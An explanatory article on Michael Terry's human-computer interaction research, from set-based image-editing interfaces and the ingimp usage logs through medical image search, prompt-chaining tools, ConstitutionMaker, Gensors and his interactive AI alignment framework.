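# Michael Terry on human-centered AI and bidirectional human-AI alignment

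## From design alternatives to medical AI: Terry's work up to 2020

Michael Terry is a research scientist at Google who works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design those systems. HCI researchers watch people use software, build interfaces meant to help them, and test whether the interfaces help. Terry began with image editors and later moved to AI.

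Elizabeth Mynatt advised his doctoral thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Set-Based User Interaction* (2005). By 2007 he was an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, the journalist Byfield reported in *Ingimp's tools may improve FOSS usability*. According to VL/HCC's *Michael Terry*, a profile for a 2024 conference, he rose to associate professor there and founded Waterloo's HCI Research Lab with Ed Lank. He had moved to Google by 2019, when his papers list its address. In May 2023, Dixon and Terry signed *Responsible AI at Google Research* as co-leads of People + AI Research (PAIR), and the 2024 profile still lists him in that role. Google Research's undated staff page, *Michael Terry*, lists papers but no job title, so it does not show whether he still co-leads the group in late 2026.

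Google launched PAIR in 2017 on the belief that AI will be more useful if its builders consider its users from the start. The group does research, makes software for inspecting AI models and publishes teaching material, including the People + AI Guidebook, a guide for teams designing AI products.

Much of PAIR's recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to an input. A prompt is the text a person writes to instruct an LLM. Dixon and Terry compare writing prompts to programming without a programming language.

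Terry's abstract for a seminar at MIT defines AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI produces desired outcomes without undesirable side effects (MIT CSAIL, *Interactive Alignment and the Design of Interactive AI*). Most alignment research leaves that job to developers, who try to train a model to follow human intentions before the public uses it. Terry's work up to 2020, which predates his use of the term, is about what users can do once the system exists.

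### Keeping several versions open

Terry's thesis started with his cousins, aged 8 and 11, who would make a blue sphere in the GIMP, a free image editor, then apply and undo filters until they liked the result. The pictures impressed him, but he also noticed how much they had to experiment to find out what the program could do, and he thought this was a poor model for creative work.

Terry drew on research on car makers. Toyota's engineers worked on several designs at once and gradually narrowed them down, while their American competitors settled early on one design and revised it until it was acceptable. Terry called software that favours this latter approach "point-based". As an alternative, he proposed "set-based" interfaces, which let a person create, change and compare several solutions at once.

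In 2002, Terry and Mynatt introduced Side Views, which previews the effects of commands on the user's own work. For example, a designer who wants to soften a photograph might have six kinds of blur to choose from. With undo, she has to try them one at a time and compare them from memory. If she saves copies instead, she has six files to keep in sync. With Side Views, she hovers over a command and a small window shows her photograph with that blur. She can pin all six windows open, or expand one into a row of previews across the range of a setting. The previews don't change the photograph itself, so she must still pick one blur to apply.

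In *Variation in Element and Action* (2004), Terry, Mynatt and colleagues removed that last constraint with a tool called Parallel Pies. Its "Add Variation" button keeps the current result as a separate version in the same workspace. If two blurs look promising, the designer can keep both. Each fills one slice of a pie, and she can drag the pie's centre to see more of either. She can later correct the colours in one version or in all of them together. The paper distinguishes variations, which are alternative solutions at one moment, from iterations, which are successive states of the same solution. Undo works well enough for iterations but does little for variations.

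Three expert users tried Parallel Pies for about an hour each and mostly liked it, though in early designs they lost track of which version was which until the team added labels. For his thesis, Terry ran two controlled experiments, one on matching the colours of a target image and one on designing colour schemes for watches, plus a third study in which pairs of people talked through the watch task. Parallel Pies led people to explore more widely and produce more alternatives in the same time. On the colour-matching task, it could also lead to solutions that took fewer operations. On the open-ended watch task, under time pressure, some people explored too much, left too little time to develop one design, and ended with worse results. Terry expected this problem to fade with practice. Side Views had a much subtler effect. People moved the sliders about half as much and sometimes came across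 options they had not considered, but he found no evidence that it changed how well they did.

The idea outlasted the thesis. Zaman (2015) lists Terry as a co-author of GEM-NI, a system for managing alternatives in generative design.

### Recording how people use open-source software

At Waterloo, Terry shifted his focus from what an image editor could offer to how people used it, about which little was known. The University of Waterloo Computer Science Club's notice for his talk *Usability in the wild* lists basic questions such as how many monitors a GIMP user has and how many layers their images contain. Developers of open-source programs, which anyone may download and modify, had no way to collect this information.

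His answer was ingimp, a version of the GIMP that recorded how people used it. He told the arts organisation Constant in 2008 that the GIMP made sense as a platform because he had already built research prototypes on it. Terry, Kay and colleagues (2008) describe five types of data: the commands used, interface events, general features of the documents, a summary of the user's computer, and the user's own description of their planned task. The team made the data public, a practice they named open instrumentation. By October 2008, ingimp had gathered 5,000 logs from over 800 users, according to FSOSS's *Painting a Picture* (2008), the abstract of a conference talk.

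Ben Lafreniere led a fuller analysis, with Terry as last author. To exclude people who had only tried the program out of curiosity, *Characterizing Large-Scale Use of a Direct Manipulation Application in the Wild* (Lafreniere, Bunt and colleagues, 2009) kept only the 211 users who had saved a document on at least two separate days. These people used on average 34 of the nearly 500 commands, and about 9 in any one session. The commands they used varied from person to person, and the vast majority of commands were each used by no more than a tenth of these people. Trimming the interface to the most popular commands would therefore remove functions that many individuals rely on. The sample leaned towards readers of technology news sites and open-source sympathisers, and most sessions were short, so the figures are weak evidence about professional artists.

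Logs record what people do, but not why developers respond to it. To find out why, Terry, Kay and Lafreniere interviewed 27 people from 11 projects for *Perceptions and Practices of Usability in the Free/Open Source Software (FOSS) Community* (2009), a technical report that became a conference paper in 2010. Some developers admitted that they rarely used their own software. They relied on "core users", a small group whose opinion they respected and who either knew the field well or tested each night's new build. Praise from these people was the main reason developers gave for working on usability. A large user base could put them off, since it brought more complaints and requests. Terry and colleagues acknowledge that a program may therefore end up fitting the people close to the project better than everyone else.

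### Image search for pathologists

At Google, Terry's work on imperfect tools turned to neural networks. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) built an image search tool for pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples for signs of disease. Carrie Cai is the first of the paper's eleven authors, and Terry is the last.

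A pathologist unsure how severe a prostate cancer is may want to see similar tissue from past patients, along with its diagnosis. A neural network can find images that look alike, but it may match a large patch of irrelevant tissue when the doctor cares about one small gland. In the next case, the doctor may care about the larger area instead. Because no single measure of similarity will suit every case, Cai and colleagues kept the network unchanged and designed ways for the doctor to redirect the search. They developed these designs over several months of sessions with three pathologists.

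Their prototype, SMILY, converts each image into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that works like the coordinates of a point. Images that look similar lie close together. Given a new image, SMILY shows about 15 of its nearest neighbours per page, and the doctor can refine the search in three ways.

Refine-by-region lets the doctor crop the part that matters, such as one gland. SMILY uses the crop as the new query and compares it only with crops of similar size. If the network cannot accept a crop of that shape, a red outline marks the area it will use.

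Refine-by-example suits features that spread across the whole image and so are hard to isolate by cropping. The doctor pins a few good results, and SMILY averages their embeddings and searches again using that average instead of the original image.

Refine-by-concept gives the doctor sliders for medical features such as "fused glands", which help to separate one grade of cancer from the next. To make them, two pathologists marked which features appeared in each of 100 images. For each feature, a simple classifier then found the boundary in the embedding space between images with the feature and images without it. The direction at right angles to that boundary is the concept's vector, V. If the query image has embedding q, moving the slider to +0.5 gives a new query,

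q′ = q + 0.5 × V,

and SMILY returns the nearest neighbours of q′. Twenty labelled images were enough to get a direction close to the one learned from all the labels. One surprise came from the other end of the slider. Users expected less of "fused glands" to mean separate glands, and sometimes got tissue with no glands at all, so the team retrained the vectors using the opposite feature as the contrast.

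Cai and colleagues first checked that the tools worked as intended. Pathologists who did not know which results came from a refined search rated how strongly the desired feature appeared, on a scale of 1 to 7. Cropping raised the average from 2.8 to 5.3, examples from 2.8 to 4.6, and concept sliders from 2.6 to 5.4. The sliders were also the most reliable, with refined results showing more of the feature in 99% of cases, compared with 82% for examples.

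Twelve other pathologists, with 1 to 20 years of experience after residency, then compared SMILY with a conventional interface that only listed the most similar images. Each diagnosed six prostate images, three with each interface. The team chose images on which pathologists had previously disagreed, so the task would not be trivial. The average ratings, again out of 7, were as follows.

| Measure | SMILY | Conventional | p-value |
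|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.025 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.034 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.003 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 6.0 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 5.8 | 2.6 | below 0.001 |
| Would keep using it in practice | 5.58 | 2.67 | 0.001 |

All twelve doctors preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". Their frustration, diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) and confidence in their decisions (p = 0.7) did not differ, though Cai and colleagues note that detecting a subtle difference in accuracy would take a full clinical trial.

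The largest gain in the table is in benevolence, a standard component of trust that roughly means the system seems to be on the user's side. Doctors trusted SMILY much more and found it somewhat more useful, but they did not measurably diagnose better with it, and more trust is good only if the system's performance justifies it. Cai and colleagues also warn that a doctor who keeps refining towards a favoured diagnosis may only be collecting support for it. One participant worried about adding too much personal interpretation through the sliders. They suggest that future systems could point out refinements the user has not tried, or flag when evidence is building for another diagnosis.

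The doctors also used the tools in a way the designers had not planned. When SMILY kept returning images of a precancerous condition, one pathologist began to wonder whether the search was wrong or they had missed something in the sample. To resolve such doubts, participants cropped out whatever they suspected of misleading the search and ran it again. They were in effect running small experiments on the network, which taught them something about its behaviour without a written explanation of how it worked.

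The paper cites none of Terry's work on design alternatives, so a link between the two is an inference, but the tools are clearly similar. Side Views shows the results of a command across a range of settings, and pathologists used the "fused glands" slider in much the same way, viewing past cases along the range to see where a borderline sample fell. In both, the designers made it easy for an expert to try things and left the underlying engine unchanged. The evidence for both is clearer on improvements in how people worked than on improvements in the quality of what they produced.

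### First meetings with an AI, and composing with one

SMILY's users learned how it behaved by experimenting with it. In *Hello AI* (2019), Cai and Terry worked with Winter and Wilcox to study what doctors want to know before they start using an AI system. They interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the system's known strengths and weaknesses, how strict it tended to be, and what its makers had optimised it for. They compared this to knowing a colleague well enough to judge that colleague's second opinion. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, still found too little understanding of how to introduce AI to users without technical backgrounds, and interviewed 12 health professionals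 and 4 students about it.

Unlike pathologists, novice composers often don't know what a good answer looks like. Ryan Louie, then at Northwestern University, led a study of these novices, with Terry and Cai among the co-authors, called *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (Louie, Coenen et al., 2020). The researchers first watched novices use an existing music AI. It produced so much music that it overwhelmed them, and its unpredictable output frustrated them.

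The team's editor, Cococo, used the same kind of model but changed the controls. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020) describes three of them. Voice lanes limit the AI to one part, such as the soprano or the bass. Example-based sliders set how closely new music should resemble an existing passage, and semantic sliders push it in a general direction, such as happier or sadder. Cococo could also offer several versions of a passage to choose from, which applies Terry's 2004 idea to an AI's output.

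Novices reported that these tools gave them more control, more confidence in their ability and a stronger sense that the piece was theirs. Magenta, Google's project on AI and music, also reports that the novices composed bit by bit and understood each part better than when the AI wrote everything at once. These findings come from a single tool and are mostly about the experience of composing. *AI Song Contest* (2020), a later paper co-written by Cai, looked at songwriters who combined many models and data sets of their own choosing, a messier situation than Cococo was built for.

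## Tools for writing, chaining and correcting prompts, 2021 to 2025

SMILY and Cococo depended on engineers to build controls for one model and one task, but anyone who can write a prompt can give an LLM a new task without code or training data. From 2021, Terry and his colleagues at Google watched people with no machine learning background try this and built tools to help where they got stuck.

### Prototyping with prompts

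In *PromptMaker* (2022), Jiang, Olson and colleagues studied eleven Google employees. Eight, mostly designers, spent three weeks in August 2021 trying out product ideas. The other three were front-end engineers who had spent several months building a prompt-based tool for creative writers. Terry proposed the initial study design and helped run the sessions, while Cai guided the research and wrote much of the paper.

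The tool, PromptMaker, has one panel for writing a prompt and another for testing it. A user can describe the task (a "zero-shot" prompt) or give examples of it (a "few-shot" prompt). For translation, a few-shot prompt might list English phrases with their French translations, then end with an English phrase for the model to translate. A slider sets the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

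The eight participants in the sprint produced eight prototypes, including one that wrote reading-comprehension questions about a paragraph, one that suggested the next move in a chess game, and one that introduced celebrities in the style of a podcast. Designers, who had previously needed to find an engineer with time to spare to learn whether an idea was feasible, could now find out themselves and bring the engineer a working prototype. Participants described sketching an idea in 20 minutes and working "maybe four times as fast".

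Writing for PAIR in 2023, Dixon and Terry said that MakerSuite, a Google product for prototyping with LLMs that PAIR contributed to, builds on PromptMaker. They also said MakerSuite cut prototyping time "from months to minutes". The PromptMaker study can't support that claim, because it recorded only participants' impressions of their speed.

Writing a good prompt was harder than it looked. One participant in a study by Jiang and colleagues wanted example sentences for vocabulary words. Telling the model to use the word in a sentence worked badly, but giving it the opening "The sentence that uses the word" to complete worked well. The researchers think the second phrasing was closer to patterns in the training data. Beginners had treated the model as a colleague who would understand a request, but they needed to think about what text was likely to come next.

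Examples were more dependable than descriptions, but most people made up their own and ran out of ideas. The model could also stick too closely to the examples. One participant included tourist descriptions of Seattle and could not get the model to write about any other city.

The hardest part was judging whether a prompt had improved. The same prompt gave different output on each run, so people could not tell whether an edit had helped or they had just been lucky. Some reran the prompt several times or tested it on subjects they knew well. The more experienced engineers complained of having to read and remember large amounts of text, and wanted a fixed set of test inputs to run after every change. Jiang and colleagues caution that when a prompt fails in such a prototype, the idea might still work with a better prompt or a specialised model, and that a few good outputs do not show that a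 product would be reliable.

### Breaking a task into a chain

People could not get models to do some tasks with a single prompt, however carefully they worded it. In *AI Chains* (2021), Wu, Terry and Cai traced this to three weaknesses in the models of the time. The models were poor at reasoning in several steps. They also wrote one word at a time, each based on the words before it, so errors built up over a long text and the output became repetitive. Small changes in a prompt's wording could also greatly change the result.

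The remedy was a prompt chain, in which each step has its own prompt and passes its output to the next. Wu, then an intern at Google, and her co-authors reviewed 73 existing demonstrations of LLMs to find steps small enough for a model to do well. They settled on eight basic operations but did not claim the list was complete.

| Operation | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Puts the input in a category | Marks a question about the square root of a banana as unanswerable |
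| Factual query | Supplies a fact | Gives the population of Washington state |
| Generation | Invents something | Writes a two-sentence horror story about breakfast |
| Ideation | Lists ideas | Suggests ways to fix crowded slides |
| Information extraction | Pulls out specific details | Finds the airport codes for a trip described in a sentence |
| Rewriting | Changes the form of the input | Turns first person into third person |
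| Split points | Turns one text into several items | Breaks feedback into separate problems |
| Compose points | Merges several items into one text | Combines problems and suggestions in a paragraph |

The paper's main example is feedback on a presentation by Alex, whose slides have too much text and whose talk wanders and does not engage the audience. The user wants a friendlier version with suggestions for each problem. Given all this in one prompt, the model wrote a rather impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for all three problems.

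The chain has three steps. A "split points" step turns the feedback into a list of three problems. An "ideation" step runs separately for each problem, and for the crowded slides it suggests more graphics and bullet points. Because each run receives only one problem, the ideas for one cannot influence the ideas for another. Finally, a "compose points" step combines the problems and suggestions into a single friendly paragraph.

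Splitting the work into steps also lets the user intervene along the way. The interface shows the chain as a flow chart beside the prompt and output of the selected step. The user can reword one step's prompt without changing the others. She can also edit a step's output, for instance by deleting a weak suggestion about slides before it reaches the final paragraph, or change the chain itself by adding, removing or reconnecting steps.

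Twenty people at a large software company, half of whom had never written a prompt, compared this chaining interface with the Sandbox, a single text box running the same model. Each did one task with both interfaces, either rewriting Alex's feedback or making at least ten English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Two outside raters, who did not know which interface had produced which result, preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the chain higher for control (6.2 against 4.5) and for help in thinking through the task (6.0 against 3.6). They took 14.6 minutes with the chain and 12.4 with the Sandbox, a difference that was not statistically significant.

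Wu and colleagues also found from usage logs that, on average, 51% of runs in the Sandbox repeated the previous run unchanged, with people hoping for a better result, compared with 36% in the chain. When people made changes, they refined the model's existing text 77% of the time with the chain and 41% without it. Otherwise, they mostly discarded the output and tried again.

These results are stronger than SMILY's because the finished work improved, as well as the experience of making it. But the researchers had designed both chains in advance. Four of the ten people making flashcards in the Sandbox wrote the English sentences themselves and used the model only to translate them, even though the default prompts showed that the model could write sentences too. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a good plan to follow.

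Chaining also had drawbacks. Nine of the twenty participants found the chains more complex and harder to learn, and four had trouble seeing how an edit would affect the final result. Three preferred the Sandbox for playing around. Splitting a task into separate steps also loses information. If Alex fails to engage the audience partly because he speaks too quietly, handling the two problems separately may produce worse advice than handling them together. In a further test on faulty charts, a chain identified the design error in all five cases but offered a useful fix in only two. A single prompt did worse, with correct reasoning in at most one.

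### Letting users build and debug their own chains

If the plan matters so much, people need to be able to make their own. For *PromptChainer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) spent three months with two engineers and three designers to learn what makes this difficult. They found that editing a step could change its output format, for example from a short phrase to a numbered list, and break every step after it. A poor answer early on could also spoil the results of later steps.

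PromptChainer is a visual editor in which each step is a box and lines carry the output of one box to the next. A box can hold a prompt, a call to an outside service like YouTube, or a small piece of code, such as one that splits a numbered list. If a user renames an input in a prompt, the editor also renames it in the diagram to keep the connection intact.

The editor gives users three ways to look for the cause of an error that passes from one step to later ones. They can test one box on its own inputs, separately from the rest of the chain. They can run the whole chain and read each box's output. Or they can pause partway, correct a box's output by hand and let the chain continue, which shows whether the later steps work when they receive good input.

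Three designers and a developer at Google each built a working chain, with an average of 5.5 boxes. One, who was building a story generator, made "The End" the last point of the outline. The next step expanded every point into a paragraph, so the story closed with a paragraph that repeated "The End". He found the cause in the editor, but needed a researcher's help to fix it with a box of code. His story also had an inconsistency that no single box had caused. The model wrote each paragraph separately, and a character named Morris, who hated eating flies at the start, seemed to enjoy them by the end.

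The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it can show that the editor is usable but not that it is better than the alternatives. Wu and colleagues also worried that participants were reluctant to consider another structure because they had drafted their prompts beforehand. They wanted future tools to let people sketch several rough chains before perfecting one, a habit Terry had recommended to image editors in his thesis.

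### Turning reactions into rules

Chains help people who can say what each step should do, but people often know only that they dislike an answer. Chatbots in 2023 would usually adjust when a user complained, though the user had to repeat the complaint in the next conversation. In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023), with Terry as last author, tried to make such corrections carry over to later conversations.

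The tool turns them into principles, written rules that it adds to the chatbot's prompt. Eight professionals who tried an early version found it hard to write these principles by hand, because they had to work out what bothered them and then phrase it as an instruction. Vague rules had little effect, and rules worked better when they specified what the chatbot should do and when, such as asking for the user's location before recommending a restaurant.

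ConstitutionMaker shows three possible replies at every turn, and the user can respond to any of them in one of three ways:

- With kudos (praise), an LLM suggests three reasons why the reply is good. The user picks one or writes their own, and a second prompt turns the reason into a principle.
- A critique works the same way with reasons why the reply is bad. The chatbot then produces new replies under the new rule.
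- With a rewrite, the user edits the reply. An LLM first describes how the two versions differ and then derives a principle from the difference.

The chatbot's full prompt consists of a description of its purpose, the principles so far and the conversation. One participant told a holiday-planning bot about a week's trip to Japan, and it immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. She wrote that the reply was bad because it ignored the user's interests. The tool turned her feedback into a principle that when a user mentions a location, the bot should ask about their interests before giving an itinerary. Users can edit any principle and rewind the conversation to see whether the bot now follows it.

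Fourteen professionals compared the tool with a version that showed one reply at a time and left them to write the principles themselves. They spent 20 minutes with each, and 12 preferred the full tool. On 7-point scales, they found that the full tool made it easier to turn feedback into principles (5.86 against 3.93) and required less mental effort (3.0 against 5.21). They also felt that their principles guided the chatbot better (5.79 against 4.0). They wrote an average of 6.78 principles per chatbot with the full tool and 4.42 with the other version.

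When people wrote principles alone, they mostly wrote rules to stop bad behaviour and did not comment on acceptable replies. With three replies to compare, they noticed things they liked, and kudos became the largest source of principles. But they chose one of the suggested reasons for 37 of the 40 kudos, while they wrote 20 of the 28 critiques in their own words. People seem to know what they dislike better than what they like, and the suggestions may have strongly influenced some of the preferences in those 37 principles.

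The comparison also changed both the number of replies and the help with writing, so it cannot separate their effects. No one independently checked whether the chatbots improved. Some rules backfired. One participant praised the bot for asking about his budget, and the resulting rule made it ask about nothing else. Another, using the simpler version, asked for at least ten recommendations in one rule and exactly one in a later rule, and the bot alternated between them. Petridis and colleagues warn that a model may stop applying older rules as the list grows.

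The name comes from a training method that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had published a year earlier. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers, and they wanted it to explain its refusals instead of dodging questions. They wrote roughly ten principles. In the first stage, a model answered requests designed to elicit harm, criticised its answers using a principle, and rewrote them. When asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, for instance, it first recommended an app, then noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advised against it. The researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle, and the researchers used those judgements as a reward signal for further training.

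In Anthropic's method, developers write the principles, the model does the criticising, and the results are used to change the model. ConstitutionMaker instead turns a person's criticism into principles and leaves the model unchanged. A chatbot's designer can therefore add or delete a rule in seconds, but the model may fail to follow it. Petridis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by training a model on principles that users have produced.

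### Camera sensors with separate tests

By 2025 Terry's group was applying the same approach to models that take images as well as text. *Gensors* (Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025) let people make home sensors by describing what a camera should look for, such as a toddler about to break something. In an early trial with a single prompt, one designer tried to detect a messy living room, but the model kept counting his pizza-patterned blanket as mess, however he phrased the exception. As people added conditions, the model began skipping some of them, and users could no longer tell which part of the prompt to change.

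Gensors splits the request into criteria, each a short question about one thing, such as whether any electrical outlets are uncovered. A fast model checks each criterion separately and gives a brief explanation, and a stronger model produces an overall verdict based on the answers. Users can replace that verdict with a simple rule, such as requiring every criterion to pass. They can write criteria themselves, ask for suggestions, or supply contrasting pictures and have the model suggest what distinguishes them. The system also suggests a test for each criterion, such as partly hiding a coin behind a larger object to see if the sensor still detects a choking hazard.

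Twelve Google employees each built two sensors at home, one for desk clutter and one for toddler safety, using Gensors for one and a single prompt for the other. One man turned off every criterion except the one that counted objects. It had counted more than eight without classifying the desk as cluttered, so he set the limit at four. He then specified in the next criterion that his mug and flower vase belonged on the desk. Participants rated Gensors higher for control (6.26 against 4.5 out of 7) and for communicating what they wanted (6.42 against 4.17). They also rated it higher for their ability to test the sensor (6.25 against 4.95), but that difference was not statistically significant.

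The suggestions reminded many people of hazards they had missed, such as uncovered outlets, but they could also mislead. One participant found them "too easy to say yes to", and one suggestion was to check the lid of a toilet in a bedroom that had no toilet. The sensors sometimes switched between "cluttered" and "uncluttered" for the same desk, which three participants sensibly took as a sign that their instructions were unclear. Liu and colleagues measured how people felt about making the sensors but not how often the sensors were right, which matters more for a device that watches a toddler.

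### What is still difficult

All of these studies used models that are now obsolete. PromptMaker, AI Chains and PromptChainer ran on versions of LaMDA, a Google model comparable to GPT-3, and Gensors ran on Gemini 1.5. A current model can rewrite Alex's feedback from one plain request, so the old reasons to search for special wording or split up a short task mostly no longer apply. Liu and colleagues expected that people would still need help working out what they want and checking whether they are getting it.

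Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who build LLM applications such as banking chatbots and call summarisers. The practitioners often found the models capable enough but struggled to spell out the rules of a particular business. One had spent two months solely adjusting prompts. They tested their changes on informal collections of examples, much as the PromptMaker participants had in 2021.

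Lee and Kahng argue that written principles, including the kind ConstitutionMaker produces, tend to stay fixed as new edge cases appear. In their system, each failure a user finds becomes a saved test, and every later version of the prompt is checked against all the saved tests. In a study with 16 people, the system led to more detailed instructions and more consistent changes in the model's behaviour than a simpler tool did. Engineers in the PromptMaker workshop had asked for something similar.

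Those interviews covered applications that answer or classify, so they provide little evidence about agents, which choose and carry out long series of steps themselves. Agents could plausibly have the problem PromptChainer addressed, in which early errors spoil later work. But PromptChainer's remedy relied on a person who had laid out the steps and knew where to pause, and an agent's user may not have laid out the steps or know where to pause.

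## Interactive alignment and tools for testing AI features, 2023 to 2024

AI Chains and ConstitutionMaker each dealt with one way in which people fail to get what they want from a model. In October 2023, Terry and four co-authors proposed a general account of the problem in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni et al., 2023). They asked how an interface can help one person align one AI to a goal while using it, and called this interactive alignment. They did not cover deceptive AI or most safety questions.

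In September 2024 they retitled the paper *Interactive AI Alignment* and revised its terms. The 2023 version set out three objectives for an interface but named only one new "gulf" between a person and an AI, the Process Gulf. The 2024 version names a gulf for each objective and changes the third objective's name from "evaluation support" to "evaluation alignment". The 2023 version had described this objective as helping the person judge the result, not as aligning the AI or its actions. The new name therefore extends "alignment" to cover what the user understands as well as what the AI does.

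### From commands to outcomes

The paper starts from a three-step cycle that applies to any software. A person gives the computer input, the computer processes it, and the person checks the output against their goal. The design researcher Donald Norman had described two gaps that people must bridge to use an interface. The Gulf of Execution is the difficulty of working out how to make the system do what you want, and the Gulf of Evaluation is the difficulty of working out what state it is in.

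A designer who wants to soften a photograph in an ordinary image editor has to know that a blur will help, find the command, and then look at the picture to decide whether it worked. With a generative AI, she describes the picture she wants and the AI chooses the operations. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen calls this "intent-based outcome specification". But she may not know what the AI will do to her photograph, or whether it took "softer" to mean blurred or paler.

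### Agreeing on what, how and whether it worked

Specification alignment means that the user and the AI agree on what the AI should do. The user must be able to state the goal, check how the AI has interpreted it and correct any mistake. The paper's running example is the request "Write a TODO app", which doesn't specify the platform, features or visual design. A helpful AI might reply that it will write a basic app in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items. The user can then object or add a constraint, such as that a beginner should be able to understand the code. The Specification Gulf is the gap between what the user wants and how the AI interprets the request.

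Specification alignment is about whether a system interprets a request correctly, which is separate from how well it carries the request out. An image generator has poor specification alignment if it omits details the user asked for, even if its pictures are photorealistic. If it includes every detail but the picture is ugly, the problem is its ability to make images.

Process alignment concerns how the AI does the work. Part of this is whether its methods are acceptable in cost, safety or ethics. For example, the user of the TODO app might forbid the AI from copying code from its training data without attribution. The other part is whether the user can control particular steps. The AI could list the software libraries it plans to use and let the user swap one, or show an outline of the program and let the user edit it. People sometimes cannot decide these things in advance. Someone who wants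 to avoid certain sources may not know which to exclude until the system shows which ones influenced its output.

The Process Gulf arises because people and AI systems can reach the same result in very different ways. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. People don't paint like that, so a user who dislikes one corner of the picture has little idea which part of the process to change.

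Evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand what the AI produced. The user can check that adding and deleting items works by running the TODO app in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Code comments, a plain-language summary or a diagram of the code's structure help the user understand it. The Validation Gulf is the gap between what the AI has produced and what the user can confirm about it.

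Verifying a result and understanding it are different tasks, and both can be hard. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program is correct. Terry and colleagues also cite the computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years but could not certify all the computer's calculations. Terry and colleagues' example of a result that is hard to understand is Move 37, played by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Experts thought the move was a mistake until detailed analysis showed that it was excellent.

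### A simpler process that people can edit

One way to cope with the Process Gulf is what the paper calls a surrogate process. After the AI produces its output as usual, a second system works backwards from the request and the output to a simpler set of steps that would give the same result. The user edits those steps instead of trying to control the AI's own process.

The main example is a spreadsheet system by Liu et al., a separate project from Gensors. The user types a request, and the system generates code but keeps it hidden. It then converts the code into pseudocode, here a numbered list of steps in ordinary language. Suppose a shop owner asks for the average value of large orders. The pseudocode might include a step that selects orders over £100. If she meant orders over £500, she changes the number, and the system generates new code from the edited steps.

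The same few lines of pseudocode help with all three objectives. They show how the system interpreted "large", let her change the procedure, and are easier to check than code. Participants in Liu et al.'s study found the pseudocode useful for understanding what the code did and for debugging it.

The conversion from code to pseudocode follows fixed rules, so the steps describe the code the system wrote, though not how the neural network produced it. The shop owner can control the program without any insight into the model, which is enough for her purposes. When a system has to infer the steps behind an output, those steps may match the real process less closely, and Terry and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate can lose fidelity.

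In the image generator Midjourney, a user types a description, gets several pictures, and can ask for variations on the closest one. A "shorten" command shows which words in the prompt had the most influence, and a "describe" command suggests prompts that would fit an uploaded picture. These features all help with specification. For process, Midjourney offers settings such as "chaos", which controls how varied the pictures are, but it does little to help users predict what a given value will do. Users can usually spot a bad picture at once but have only indirect ways to fix it. An error in the shop owner's hidden code is hard to see, but once she finds it in the pseudocode, she can correct that exact step.

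Terry and colleagues also use the framework to propose a new feature for image generators, which would draw links between the objects named in a prompt and their places in the picture. People can judge a picture quickly, but the links would let them check that nothing is missing.

### How much the framework establishes

The paper analyzes four existing systems that the authors chose: Midjourney, the spreadsheet system, the coding assistant Copilot, and PromptPaint, a research tool that lets people blend prompts like paints on a palette. It reports no new experiment, so the claim that such features improve people's experience depends on studies of the individual systems. It also does not compare an interface designed with the framework to one designed without it. The framework works best as a checklist for designers, because its categories overlap too much for a strict classification, as the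 pseudocode shows.

Applying the checklist too literally could make software tiresome to use. Terry and colleagues warn against requiring agreement on everything before the AI acts. A wrong first draft of a TODO app does almost no harm, so it is often quicker to let the AI write one and then ask for changes. Copilot works this way, offering code that programmers can ignore. If an action is expensive, unsafe or impossible to undo, the user should be able to check the plan first. This rule works well at the extremes but is less helpful for a long task made up of many low-stakes steps, where an early mistake can spoil the rest, as in a prompt chain.

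The 2024 version also says that, for very capable AI, all three gulfs may be impossible to close fully. A good interface would still help, but users might have to rely on work they could neither check completely nor understand.

In 2023 Terry and colleagues distinguished users, who judge an output because they need it, from people who rate outputs to help train a model, and focused on users. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) extends their term "evaluation alignment" to raters. One of Shi's examples, DxHF, breaks two answers into separate factual claims and draws lines between similar ones, so that a rater can compare them without holding two long texts in mind. Better judgements by raters could improve the model for everyone, whereas the pseudocode helps only the person reading it.

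### Can users look inside the model?

Surrogate processes do not expose the model's internal workings. The alternative is mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Terry and colleagues were cautious about this approach in 2023, noting that researchers had needed considerable effort to explain how even a one-layer network did modular arithmetic, the kind used to tell time on a clock. But they also argued that users could have meaningful control without knowing such details, because people can describe an AI at many levels.

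Leading interpretability teams have since moved in a similar direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models at different levels of abstraction.

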